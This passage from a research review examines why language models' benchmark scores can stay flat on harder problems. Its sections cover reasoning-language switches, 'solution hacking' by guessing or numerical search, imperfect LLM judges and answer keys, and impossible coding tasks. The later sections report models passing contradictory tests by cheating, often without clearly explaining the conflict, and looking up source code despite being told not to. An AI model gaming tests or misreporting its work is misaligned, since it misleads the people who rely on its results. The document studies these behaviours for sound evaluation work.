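Researchers can also compare a trace with the model's internal activity. Wang, Lange and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which converts the activity at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. They recorded which alphabet these words were in while three DeepSeek models solved knights-and-knaves puzzles. For questions in Hindi, the share of the Latin alphabet rose with difficulty both inside the models and in their traces, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.92.

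This suggests that the language of a trace reflects something about the model's internal processing. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. The method also identifies the alphabet of a trace, not how the model solved the puzzle, so it can't show whether the models reasoned differently about larger puzzles.

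In the largest of these models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the Latin alphabet dominated the internal layers at every difficulty level examined, and the Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers. The model seems to have worked mainly in something close to English and converted the result into Hindi at the end. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B does the same with Bengali, its switch of language on medium problems was a smaller change than it appears in the traces. The model may have stopped translating its steps without changing how it did the mathematics.

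## Hard science questions: a change to guessing and numerical search

A model that guesses an answer instead of deriving it has changed its method, whereas one that reasons in English instead of Bengali may still do the same mathematics. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that guessing and similar behaviour were more common on harder benchmarks in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The paper did not report a flat performance curve, but its results suggest how one could arise, because a benchmark that checks only final answers gives a correct guess the same credit as a full derivation.

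### What counts as solution hacking

Ren and colleagues define *solution hacking* as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step with a method that experts would not accept for that problem. Experts may accept several methods, so a solution isn't hacked just because it differs from the published one. To decide, Ren and colleagues ask three questions:

- Does the guess or search replace an essential step? Guessing a minor intermediate value does not count.
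- Does it avoid the ability that the problem tests, or is it another legitimate way to use that ability?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that one candidate fits some of the conditions?

In their main example, the problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. Consecutive primes of this size are close together, so all six must be near the sixth root of the product, about 200,162. The model tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 to find the primes, then multiplied runs of six until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory that the problem was supposed to test.

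The example is debatable. A whole number has only one factorization into primes, so once the search finds six primes that multiply to the given number, no other answer is possible. The search therefore establishes the answer, which is what the third question asks for. Ren and colleagues don't describe the derivation they expected instead.

Two chemistry solutions illustrate the distinction. In both, the model had to identify a metal salt and tried possible compounds. In the legitimate solution, it first turned the data into an equation, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. In the hacked one, it recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that the compound is 81% thallium by mass, as the problem required. It never calculated the percentage for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had no grounds for excluding them.

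Trying candidates is therefore legitimate if it rules out the other possibilities. Likewise, checking cases can prove a general claim only if it covers every case. One model gave a formula for the longest closed tour through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle after checking it only for 4, 6 and 8 points.

Unlike the primes example, most hacking did not involve a search. In physics, 66% of hacked solutions relied on a guessed or remembered formula, and in chemistry, 60% relied on a guessed answer. Numerical search, partial enumeration and guessing from a pattern together made up a quarter of the cases in mathematics and at most 7% in the other subjects. Some guesses may come from leaked answers. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues describe solutions that jump to the correct answer without a valid derivation, and their experiments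 link these jumps to recall.

### The experts and the automatic judge

Ren and colleagues had PhD experts label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one expert per solution. The experts labelled 35% of them as hacked. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an early version of their automatic judge had flagged, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often these models hack.

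They used the labels to build a better judge, in which the same three models vote on each solution. The judge receives the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. When one of the three models wrote the solution, it doesn't vote, and the judge flags the solution only if the other two both vote to flag it.

The judge agreed with the experts about 75% of the time, which is only moderately good, since a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed about 65% of the time. The actual judge flagged 61% of the solutions the experts considered hacked and wrongly flagged 17% of the others.

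Because the judge missed more hacked solutions (40) than it wrongly flagged (32), Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds. But the direction of the error also depends on how common hacking is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how a judge's two error rates bias the share it reports. If the true share of hacked solutions is h, this judge should flag about

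0.61h + 0.17(1 − h)

It flags too few solutions when 50% are hacked (39%) and too many when 10% are hacked (21%). The share it flags matches the share that are hacked at about 30%.

This calculation probably exaggerates the false alarms, because the labelled sample contained extra flagged solutions. Ren and colleagues separately corrected for this, using the early version of the judge. The correction raised the estimates for the three strongest models from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. So the overall rates on hard problems may well be too low, but a low rate for an individual model could still be too high.

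### More hacking on harder benchmarks

Ren and colleagues compared three groups of problems. The common problems came from textbooks and the two easiest levels of MATH-500. The Olympiad problems came from competitions and similar benchmarks. The hardest problems came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. The table shows the share of solutions that the judge flagged.

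| Subject | Common problems | Olympiad problems | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| All | 2.2% | 28.3% | 37.4% |

These figures include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition of solution hacking covers only correct ones, so they show how often models tried to guess or search, not how much doing so raised their scores. The groups also differ in their models: strong models answered the common problems, while the other two groups include weaker ones such as GPT-4.1. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rise is smaller but still clear, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

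The groups differ in more than difficulty. PHYBench, a physics benchmark in the Olympiad group, is among the hardest benchmarks, but the judge flagged only 16% of solutions to its problems, compared with 42% for the mathematics problems in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names of compounds are easier to guess and check than the formulas PHYBench requires.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a switch because it uses a single type of problem with 20 levels of complexity. Each problem describes some trains and labels each one as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and the scoring program accepted these lists because they sorted the trains correctly.

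To detect this, Helff and colleagues tested the same answer on a copy of the problem with the trains and cars renamed. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of names doesn't. Across all the models, they found 40 such lists at the ten easier levels and 458 at the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. No expert has to judge which methods are legitimate, though the test covers only one kind of task.

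Models may guess because they can't find a better method. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave models difficult brainteasers that people had solved with an insight. The models used brute force more often on problems where they failed to summarize the human solution accurately.

Training may encourage the habit too. Ren and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so a guess that might be right is better than giving up. They didn't test this, but Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model on their train problems. The copy rewarded by the ordinary scoring program increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, which didn't happen when the other copy was rewarded only for answers that still worked after renaming.

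Newer models don't necessarily hack more. On a shared set of hard problems, the hacking rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* also found, contrary to an earlier study, that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning was smaller for the best and largest models.

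### How hacked answers could keep a curve flat

To measure the effect on scores, Ren and colleagues use *derivation-adjusted accuracy*, the share of problems for which a model gives a correct answer that isn't hacked. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the Olympiad and HLE problems correctly, and the judge flagged 21.0% of those correct answers. Its derivation-adjusted accuracy is therefore

48.1% × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%

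The table shows this calculation for five of the 11 models.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but comes third after the adjustment. This ranking is uncertain, partly because Gemini was one of the three judges. Flagging a Gemini solution required both other judges to agree, while flagging a GPT-5.5 solution required any two of the three. Some of the flags on GPT-5.5's answers are also probably false alarms.

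The next table uses invented figures to show how hacking could flatten a curve.

| Difficulty | Correct and derived | Correct but hacked | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 58% | 2% | 60% |
| Level 2 | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Level 3 | 42% | 18% | 60% |
| Level 4 | 34% | 26% | 60% |

The model derives fewer and fewer answers, but correct guesses make up the difference, so its reported accuracy stays at 60%. If another model derived exactly as many answers but never guessed, its accuracy would fall from 58% to 34%, and people might wrongly conclude that the first model was much better at deriving answers to hard problems.

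The guesses would have to succeed often for this to happen. In every 100 problems at level 4, the invented model derives 34 answers and correctly guesses 26 of the other 66, or 39%. GPT-5.5 gave correct but hacked answers to only about 16% of the problems whose answers it did not correctly derive. Hacking at that rate would make a curve fall more slowly but would rarely keep it flat. A flat curve would be more likely if the answers to the hardest problems were especially easy to guess and check.

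Hacking also raises a score only if it leads to correct answers. About 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's hacked solutions had the right answer, compared with 7% of GPT-4.1's. So although GPT-4.1 hacked far more often, it gained less from it.

### Telling models not to guess

Ren and colleagues also tested whether models could derive the answers when told not to guess. They wrote four instructions and let the models decline to answer if they couldn't find a rigorous solution. The strictest instruction required the model to name its method before starting and label every key step as derived or guessed.

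On a set of hard mathematics problems, this instruction reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, but derivation-adjusted accuracy only from 41.2% to 35.2%. The models declined to answer 27.3% of the problems. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy had come from hacking.

That is true, but the instruction also had a substantial cost. Of the 13.3 points lost, 7.3 came from hacked answers and 6.0 from properly derived ones. The milder instructions worked better on the full set of problems in all three subjects:

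| Instruction | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Do not use any of the listed methods | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer must be right | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Search only where it is the intended method | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Name the method first and label each step | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The list of forbidden methods roughly halved the number of correct but hacked answers but left the number of derived ones almost unchanged. If the models had been able to derive the answers they guessed, derivation-adjusted accuracy should have risen. On most of these problems, the models apparently guessed because they had no better method.

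There were exceptions on the easier problems. In Olympiad mathematics, derivation-adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the models had to prove their answers. In those cases, some models seem to have guessed answers they could have derived.

This experiment resembles removing the code tool in the Boolean circuit tests but is less conclusive, because a model can ignore the instruction or present a guess as a derivation. The early version of the judge accepted one model's claim to have checked thoroughly that a number was prime, but a human expert found that the number is 23² × 1867.

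### Grading the method as well as the answer

Checking each step for mistakes can miss a hacked solution, because its steps may all be correct, as in the search for the six primes. When Ren and colleagues tried a program that checks solutions this way, it found nothing wrong with 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53.0% of the legitimate ones for small errors.

Showing the correct answer to a judge can also mislead it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to physics questions from HLE. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 contained a false step. Eight models then looked for errors in the solutions, with and without seeing the correct answer. Seeing it helped them flag solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped them find errors in solutions with correct answers.

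Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models each flawed solution's own wrong answer and told them it was correct. The share of flawed solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer. The models evidently relied heavily on whether the solution's answer matched the one they were given. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the correct answer from their judge.

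Human labels are uncertain too. Each solution in the study by Ren and colleagues had only one expert label, so we can't tell how often another expert would have disagreed. The experts reviewed their own labels, but that wouldn't reveal disagreement between experts over which methods are acceptable. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on where the first one was. They weren't judging whether solutions were hacked, which may be harder because it depends on what a problem is supposed to test. If two experts would agree only 85% of the time, a judge that agrees with one of them 75% of the time is doing fairly well.

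The answer keys are another problem. Ren and colleagues report that about 3% of the problems their experts saw were defective, but other researchers found many more faults in HLE. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only 668 of HLE's 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed flawed physics questions from HLE and corrected the grading. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% on the original 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained.

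Answer-only scores can therefore be too low as well as too high. Derivation-adjusted accuracy corrects only for hacking, since it gives no credit for a sound derivation whose answer doesn't match a faulty key. If harder questions are more likely to have faulty keys, accuracy will fall with difficulty even for a model that solves them all. Faulty questions may also increase hacking, because no sound derivation leads to the expected answer when the task is impossible.

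### Is finding the answer enough?

If hacked answers kept a curve flat, the model would really have changed its method, and Helff and colleagues' experiment shows that this can happen within a single type of problem. But the score would still be an artefact if the benchmark was meant to measure how well models derive answers, as with copying the last number in the coin test.

One objection is that finding an answer by search is a useful skill. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* (2025) found that Grok 4 tends to solve competition problems through long calculations where a person might look for an elegant idea, and concluded that "Grinds are good, if you can get them." In one problem it discusses, the task is to count the triples of whole numbers up to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can solve this completely by checking every triple, although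 people are supposed to solve it by hand.

Some research problems are solved just by finding an object that meets the stated conditions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes unsolved problems for which a program can check a proposed solution, such as whole numbers that satisfy an equation. If the check was conclusive, nobody would object that a model had found the solution by an inelegant search.

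The objection is therefore a good defence of the model that found the six primes, but a weaker defence of the one that recalled thallium sulphate, because that model hadn't excluded the alternatives. The same problem can arise in advanced mathematics. Fourteen mathematicians who reviewed 29 of o3-mini's reasoning traces for Epoch AI found a case in which the model made a conjecture, used it without trying to prove it, and got the correct answer. The question came from FrontierMath, a benchmark designed to resist guessing.

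An unsupported guess can raise a model's benchmark score, but it is worth much less to someone asking a new scientific question, who usually has no answer key to check it against. How a model reaches a result also affects whether the result will hold in other conditions. *Position*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that do scientific research, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in simulated data. In eight of them, the agents used incorrect reasoning to reach results that looked right but failed when the conditions changed.

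## Which controls separate the explanations

Grading a model's method as well as its answer can show that the model guessed, but the other possible causes of a flat curve need different controls. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | What was flat | Best-supported explanation | Control that showed it | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi and other long tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, at lengths where two other models failed | A lower error rate | Longer tasks, on which its accuracy also fell | Whether the three models follow the same procedure |
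| Needle in a haystack | Retrieval from texts of up to a million tokens | Matching words between question and text | Questions without shared words, on which accuracy fell with length | How much of the fall came from the need for outside knowledge |
| Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 | A small model's accuracy at levels 1 and 5 (26% and 22%) | Probably the prompt format, with leakage a wider problem for the family's scores | Partial problems, which a larger Qwen2.5 model often completed word for word | How much leakage affected each level |
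| DeepSeek R1 on 3-SAT | Accuracy as working assignments became rarer | Longer reasoning with some backtracking | Comparison with V3, and reading the traces | Whether R1 had a general search method |
| Boolean circuits | Claude Opus 4.8 at depths 127 and 255 (98% at both) | Running code | Removing the code tool, after which accuracy collapsed | How well a model trained to work without code would do |
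| Mathematics in Bengali | A small DeepSeek model on low and medium problems (48% and 51%) | A different kind of problem, a change of reasoning language, or both | Forcing related models to reason in one language | What this model would score if it had to reason in Bengali |
| Hard science questions | Nothing yet, though correct guesses could flatten a curve | Guessing instead of deriving | Expert labels, and renamed copies of logic problems | Whether guesses succeed often enough to keep a curve level |

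The needle test and the Boolean circuits have the clearest explanations. In both, researchers changed one thing, and the same model's curve changed from flat to falling, or from falling to flat. The other cases rely more on comparisons between models or between sets of problems, which usually differ in several ways.

### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows how six controls should affect accuracy on the hardest problems under each of the seven explanations. The column for matched pairs shows how often the model should get both problems right. The control in the last column requires the model to use the same procedure as the models that fail.

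| Explanation | Much longer problems | Fresh problems | Suspected cue removed | Matched pairs | Tools switched off | Other models' procedure forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low error rate | Falls | No change | No change | Often | No change | No change |
| Different valid strategy | Depends on the strategy | No change | No change | Often | No change | Falls |
| External tool | Little change | No change | No change | Often | Falls | Falls |
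| Shortcut | Little change | No change if the cue remains | Falls | Rarely, if the cue is the same in both | No change | Falls |
| Leakage | Falls | Falls | May fall | Rarely | Falls only if the model looked up answers | May fall |
| Constant answering | No change if the mix of answers is the same | Same condition | No change | Never | No change | May fall |
| Axis not hard for this model | No change | No change | No change | Often | No change | No change |

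Much longer problems are the only control that separates a low error rate from a difficulty scale that does not make problems harder for the model. A low error rate can be clearly separated from a different valid strategy only by making the model follow the procedure other models use. These predictions assume a single cause. A model that recalls some answers and works out the rest would show a smaller drop on fresh problems than one that recalls them all. Confirming a prediction of "no change" also requires an equivalence test.

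The new problems may contain shortcuts too. Xu and Guan (2026) checked for this in *SILICA* before they tested any model. Each problem describes a set of possible invented languages and gives three clues about which one is in use. The same clues come with two questions. They determine the answer to only one, so the model should answer that question and decline the other. A model that always answers, or always declines, correctly decides whether to answer half the time.

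The first design failed this check, because a simple rule that ignored the clues made the right decision 93% of the time. A revised design also failed, because the number of languages that still fitted the clues predicted every correct decision. In the final version, every shortcut program that Xu and Guan tried scored exactly 50%. A model can no longer succeed with those shortcuts, though others could exist. Four Qwen2.5 models that kept to the required format answered almost equally often whether or not the clues settled the question.

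### Tasks that no legitimate solution can pass

A benchmark with automatic scoring can include tasks on which the correct score is zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes such tasks from two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithm problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software), by changing the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7.

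In the *one-off* version, one test requires a wrong result. In the *conflicting* version, an added test contradicts an existing one. The instructions are to follow the specification and report any conflict, so any pass violates them. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting software tasks and 76% of the one-off ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

These rates are valid only if the tasks really are impossible. Zhong and colleagues ran the software tests on the original correct repair and on the unrepaired program, and discarded any task whose tests either one passed. They had no standard solutions for a similar check on LiveCodeBench, so the rates there are less certain.

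The rates also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting software tasks, where the instructions were already strict, an option to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Hacking rates vary among newer models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, and 20.0% when a prompt told it not to hack. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

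In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks of the same kind and had each of seven models make 120 attempts in total. When a model cheated, they also checked whether its final report clearly explained the conflict.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Clear explanation in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
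| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |

The prompt told the models to follow the specification but also said that a task counts as accepted when all tests pass. Some models may have taken the tests to be the real requirement. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence that gave the specification priority and told the models to leave the faulty test failing, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. The high cheating rates therefore reflect how models resolve conflicting instructions as well as whether they will break a clear rule. The tasks and prompts differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the figures can't show whether cheating has become more common since 2025.

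### Cheating when a legitimate solution exists

A model's cheating rate on impossible tasks is not its cheating rate on possible ones. On an impossible task, the model can only cheat or fail, but on a possible task it may also find a legitimate solution. Suppose it solves a share s of the tasks legitimately and cheats successfully on a share c of the rest. Its reported accuracy is then

s + (1 − s) · c

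The table applies this to an invented model that cheats on 54% of the tasks it can't solve.

| Tasks | Solved legitimately | Reported accuracy | Share of passes that are illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 91% | 12% |
| Hard | 20% | 63% | 68% |
| Impossible | 0% | 54% | 100% |

Cheating reduces the gap between easy and hard tasks from 60 points to 28. But this calculation assumes that the cheating rate, c, is the same on possible and impossible tasks, which may be wrong. A model may cheat less on possible tasks because their tests make sense, or more because, unlike impossible ones, they have correct solutions that it might find somewhere.

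Researchers have to examine successful attempts to learn how often models cheat on solvable tasks. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge 3,810 successful attempts on five benchmarks. The table shows the share of passed tasks on SWEBench Pro, a software benchmark, for which they confirmed cheating.

| Anthropic model | Rate | OpenAI model | Rate |
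|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

GPT-5.1's 2% is far below the 54% and 76% that its close predecessor GPT-5 scored on impossible software tasks. Although the models, tasks and prompts differ, the gap is a good reason not to estimate one rate from the other. The rates in the table also depend on each model's access to the internet and to earlier versions of the software, and the researchers did not equalize that access.

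Selection also affects the rate, because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task is then no longer counted. Luo and colleagues checked this by comparing the two Fable models on the 36 tasks that both passed. Fable 5's rate was still 67% and Fable 5.1's was 11%, so selection explains only a small part of the drop.

How researchers count cheating can change the apparent effect of difficulty. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts to cheat. METR didn't consider any of these values reliable.

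A ban in the prompt does not reliably prevent cheating. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where models have to rebuild existing programs, researchers gave some models unrestricted internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of language models flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up source code.

Blocking one route to the answer may not be enough either. Luo and colleagues found that a model could still reach the same information another way, so they reran the models after each repair and examined the new passes. No attempt against the final repairs reached the protected information.

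To investigate a flat curve, a researcher could add impossible tasks at every level of difficulty. If a model passed more of them at the harder levels, cheating could be helping to keep its ordinary score steady. But the researcher could not correct that score by subtracting the pass rate on impossible tasks.

### Questions built from invented facts

Fresh problems are harder to make when a test depends on real facts, because the training text may already connect a new question with its answer. This is especially true of two-hop questions, which require the model to combine two facts. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted that year's Games. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may appear together so often in the training text that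 the model gives the right answer without working out the year.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) filtered out questions that models might answer through shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept a question only if its starting name and its answer never appeared in the same document. They also gave each model the question without the name, and if the model still answered correctly, they excluded the question from that model's score because it might have guessed.

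The models had to answer without writing any steps. When they knew both facts, the best models answered about 80% of the questions correctly if the linking fact was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year. The models' average score was about three times as high on similar unfiltered questions. GPT-4o scored 7.6% on the filtered questions and 92.8% when it could write out the steps.

Every question had two hops, so the number of hops can't explain the gap between countries and years. The overall score mostly reflects the questions about years, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 in the dataset, while only 166 are about countries. If a benchmark had more country questions at its harder levels, accuracy could stay flat or rise even though other features made the questions harder.

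The filter isn't perfect, because most developers don't publish their training text, so the 4.8 billion documents are only a substitute for it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They then asked where Russ's spouse was born, a question whose answer could not have been in the original training text.

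The models could recall the individual facts and usually answered correctly when they wrote out the steps. Without steps, they did no better than chance. But they could combine invented facts that appeared together in a training document or in the prompt, and could often combine an invented fact with a real one.

Success on invented facts is therefore strong evidence against recall, but failure is weak evidence that a model can't combine facts, because the model may handle facts from brief extra training differently from facts it learned earlier. Balesni and colleagues warn against both mistaking recall for combining facts and treating such failures as proof of inability.

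More recent models do better with real facts. One test includes questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which a particular person died. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, and 46% and 18% without the filler. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. All the models in the test were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

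These figures are weaker evidence against recall than results with invented facts, although the questions combine facts that rarely occur together. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning also cannot be turned off. The test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but the service may sometimes have hidden the reasoning. Even if the scores are accurate, they fall steeply with each extra hop. If scores stayed flat from two hops to four with invented facts in the prompt, that would rule out remembered answers, but it would not show whether the model combined the facts one at a time or used some cue in the prompt.

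### Stable averages that hide unstable answers

A flat average can also hide changes in individual answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, but some questions became harder for it and others easier.

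GPT-4.1 shows most clearly that a flat average can hide losses on some questions. Its average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, stayed at 78.0%, but accuracy fell by 19.7 points on the tenth of the questions where the made-up words did the most harm. Gains on other questions cancelled out these losses.

To measure such changes, Zhang and colleagues calculate *instability*, the average size of the change in accuracy per question, regardless of direction. If accuracy on one question rises from 50% to 90% and accuracy on another falls from 90% to 50%, the average change is zero but the instability is 40 percentage points. A second measure is the average drop in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

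Both measures need repeated runs, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. Even with 20 runs in each set, if a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the two sets will differ by 12.5 percentage points on average by chance alone.

They estimated this noise by drawing both sets at random from the runs without extra text, and subtracted it from their measures. The 19.7-point figure for GPT-4.1 is the result after this subtraction.

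The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so researchers can't use one model to find questions that will be unstable for another. Letting GPT-4.1 reason step by step reduced its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

For a flat curve, item-level analysis is most useful when researchers run the same problems under two conditions, such as with and without a tool. Changes in the answers are evidence that the tool matters only if they are larger than the changes between repeated runs under the same condition. The analysis can't show by itself that the model changed strategy, since putting made-up words in the problems can also change the answers.

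Comparing difficulty levels is harder because they normally contain different problems. A researcher could create linked problems by adding 45 moves to a five-move coin problem. The average could then stay flat even if some problems became harder with the extra moves and others became easier, perhaps because the longer text contained a shortcut.

### One flat curve, from the first check to the last

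Suppose the third model in the coin test answers 360 of 400 problems correctly at 5 moves and the same number at 50. A researcher could test the explanations in this order, starting with the one that takes the least work to test. All the results are invented.

1. Reanalyse the existing answers. The 90% confidence interval for the difference is about ±3.5 points, which rules out a fall of five points or more over this range. The most common correct answer would score only 8% if given every time, which rules out constant answering. At each length, 37 of the 40 errors are on problems that use the word "swap", which the model interprets differently from the answer key. It gets every such problem wrong. Without these problems, its accuracy is 99% at both lengths.
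2. Run simple programs on the problems. One copies the last number in the text, another adds up all the numbers, and none scores above 12%. This rules out those shortcuts but not others.
3. Generate fresh problems with new numbers and colours. Accuracy stays at 99%, which rules out recall of the published answers. It doesn't rule out practice on similar problems.
4. Generate matched pairs in which one move puts 4 coins in the red box instead of 3. The model gets both problems right in 98% of pairs, whether the changed move comes early or late. This rules out shortcuts that ignore the moves affecting the red box.
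5. Generate much longer problems. Accuracy is 95% at 500 moves and 61% at 5,000. This rules out the idea that extra moves are never hard for this model.
6. Switch off the tools and log every call. Accuracy stays at 99% for 50 moves and 95% for 500, which rules out running code as the cause. With a hosted model, this step may take considerable work, or the provider may not allow it.

The errors on "swap" problems explain why the curve was flat at 90% instead of 99%. Slips on individual moves could not have caused these errors. If such slips were independent and reduced accuracy to 90% at 5 moves, accuracy at 50 moves would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

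Two explanations remain. The model may update all five boxes after every move, as the other models do, but rarely make a mistake. Or it may follow only the moves that affect the red box. Both fit all the results so far, including the decline on longer problems.

Each move affects two of the five boxes, so about two-fifths of random moves affect the red one. A problem with 5,000 moves has about 2,000 of them. If the model makes a mistake on one red-box move in 4,000, its chance of getting the total right is

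(1 − 1/4,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

This is true whether or not the model also tracks the other boxes. Each move states how many coins to transfer, so a mistake about the blue box doesn't affect the red total. More problems of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the same curve.

The reasoning trace might show only the red total, which would favour selective tracking. But the model could be tracking the other boxes without writing them down. To separate the explanations, the researcher has to change the procedure. One way is to make the model write all five totals after every move, then only the red total, and compare both conditions with its free choice:

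| Procedure | 5 moves | 50 moves |
|---|---|---|
| All five totals | 99% | 40% |
| Red total only | 99% | 99% |
| Free choice | 99% | 99% |

These results would be good evidence that the model normally tracks only the red box. When it has to track all five, it scores lower than usual on the longer problems. The instruction doesn't noticeably lower its score at 5 moves, so it is unlikely to confuse the model in general.

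The fall in accuracy could still come from longer output. The researcher could test this by making the model write the red total five times after every move. If accuracy stays near 99%, longer output alone is not the cause.

If all three procedures gave 99%, the results would still fit both explanations. If accuracy fell only when the model had to write the red total alone, the model would probably be using the other totals in some way.

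If a researcher asked for the totals of all five boxes and the model did well, the result would show that it can track five boxes. The model might still ignore four of them when the question is only about the red one, so this test would not settle which explanation is right.

### Evidence for a strategy switch

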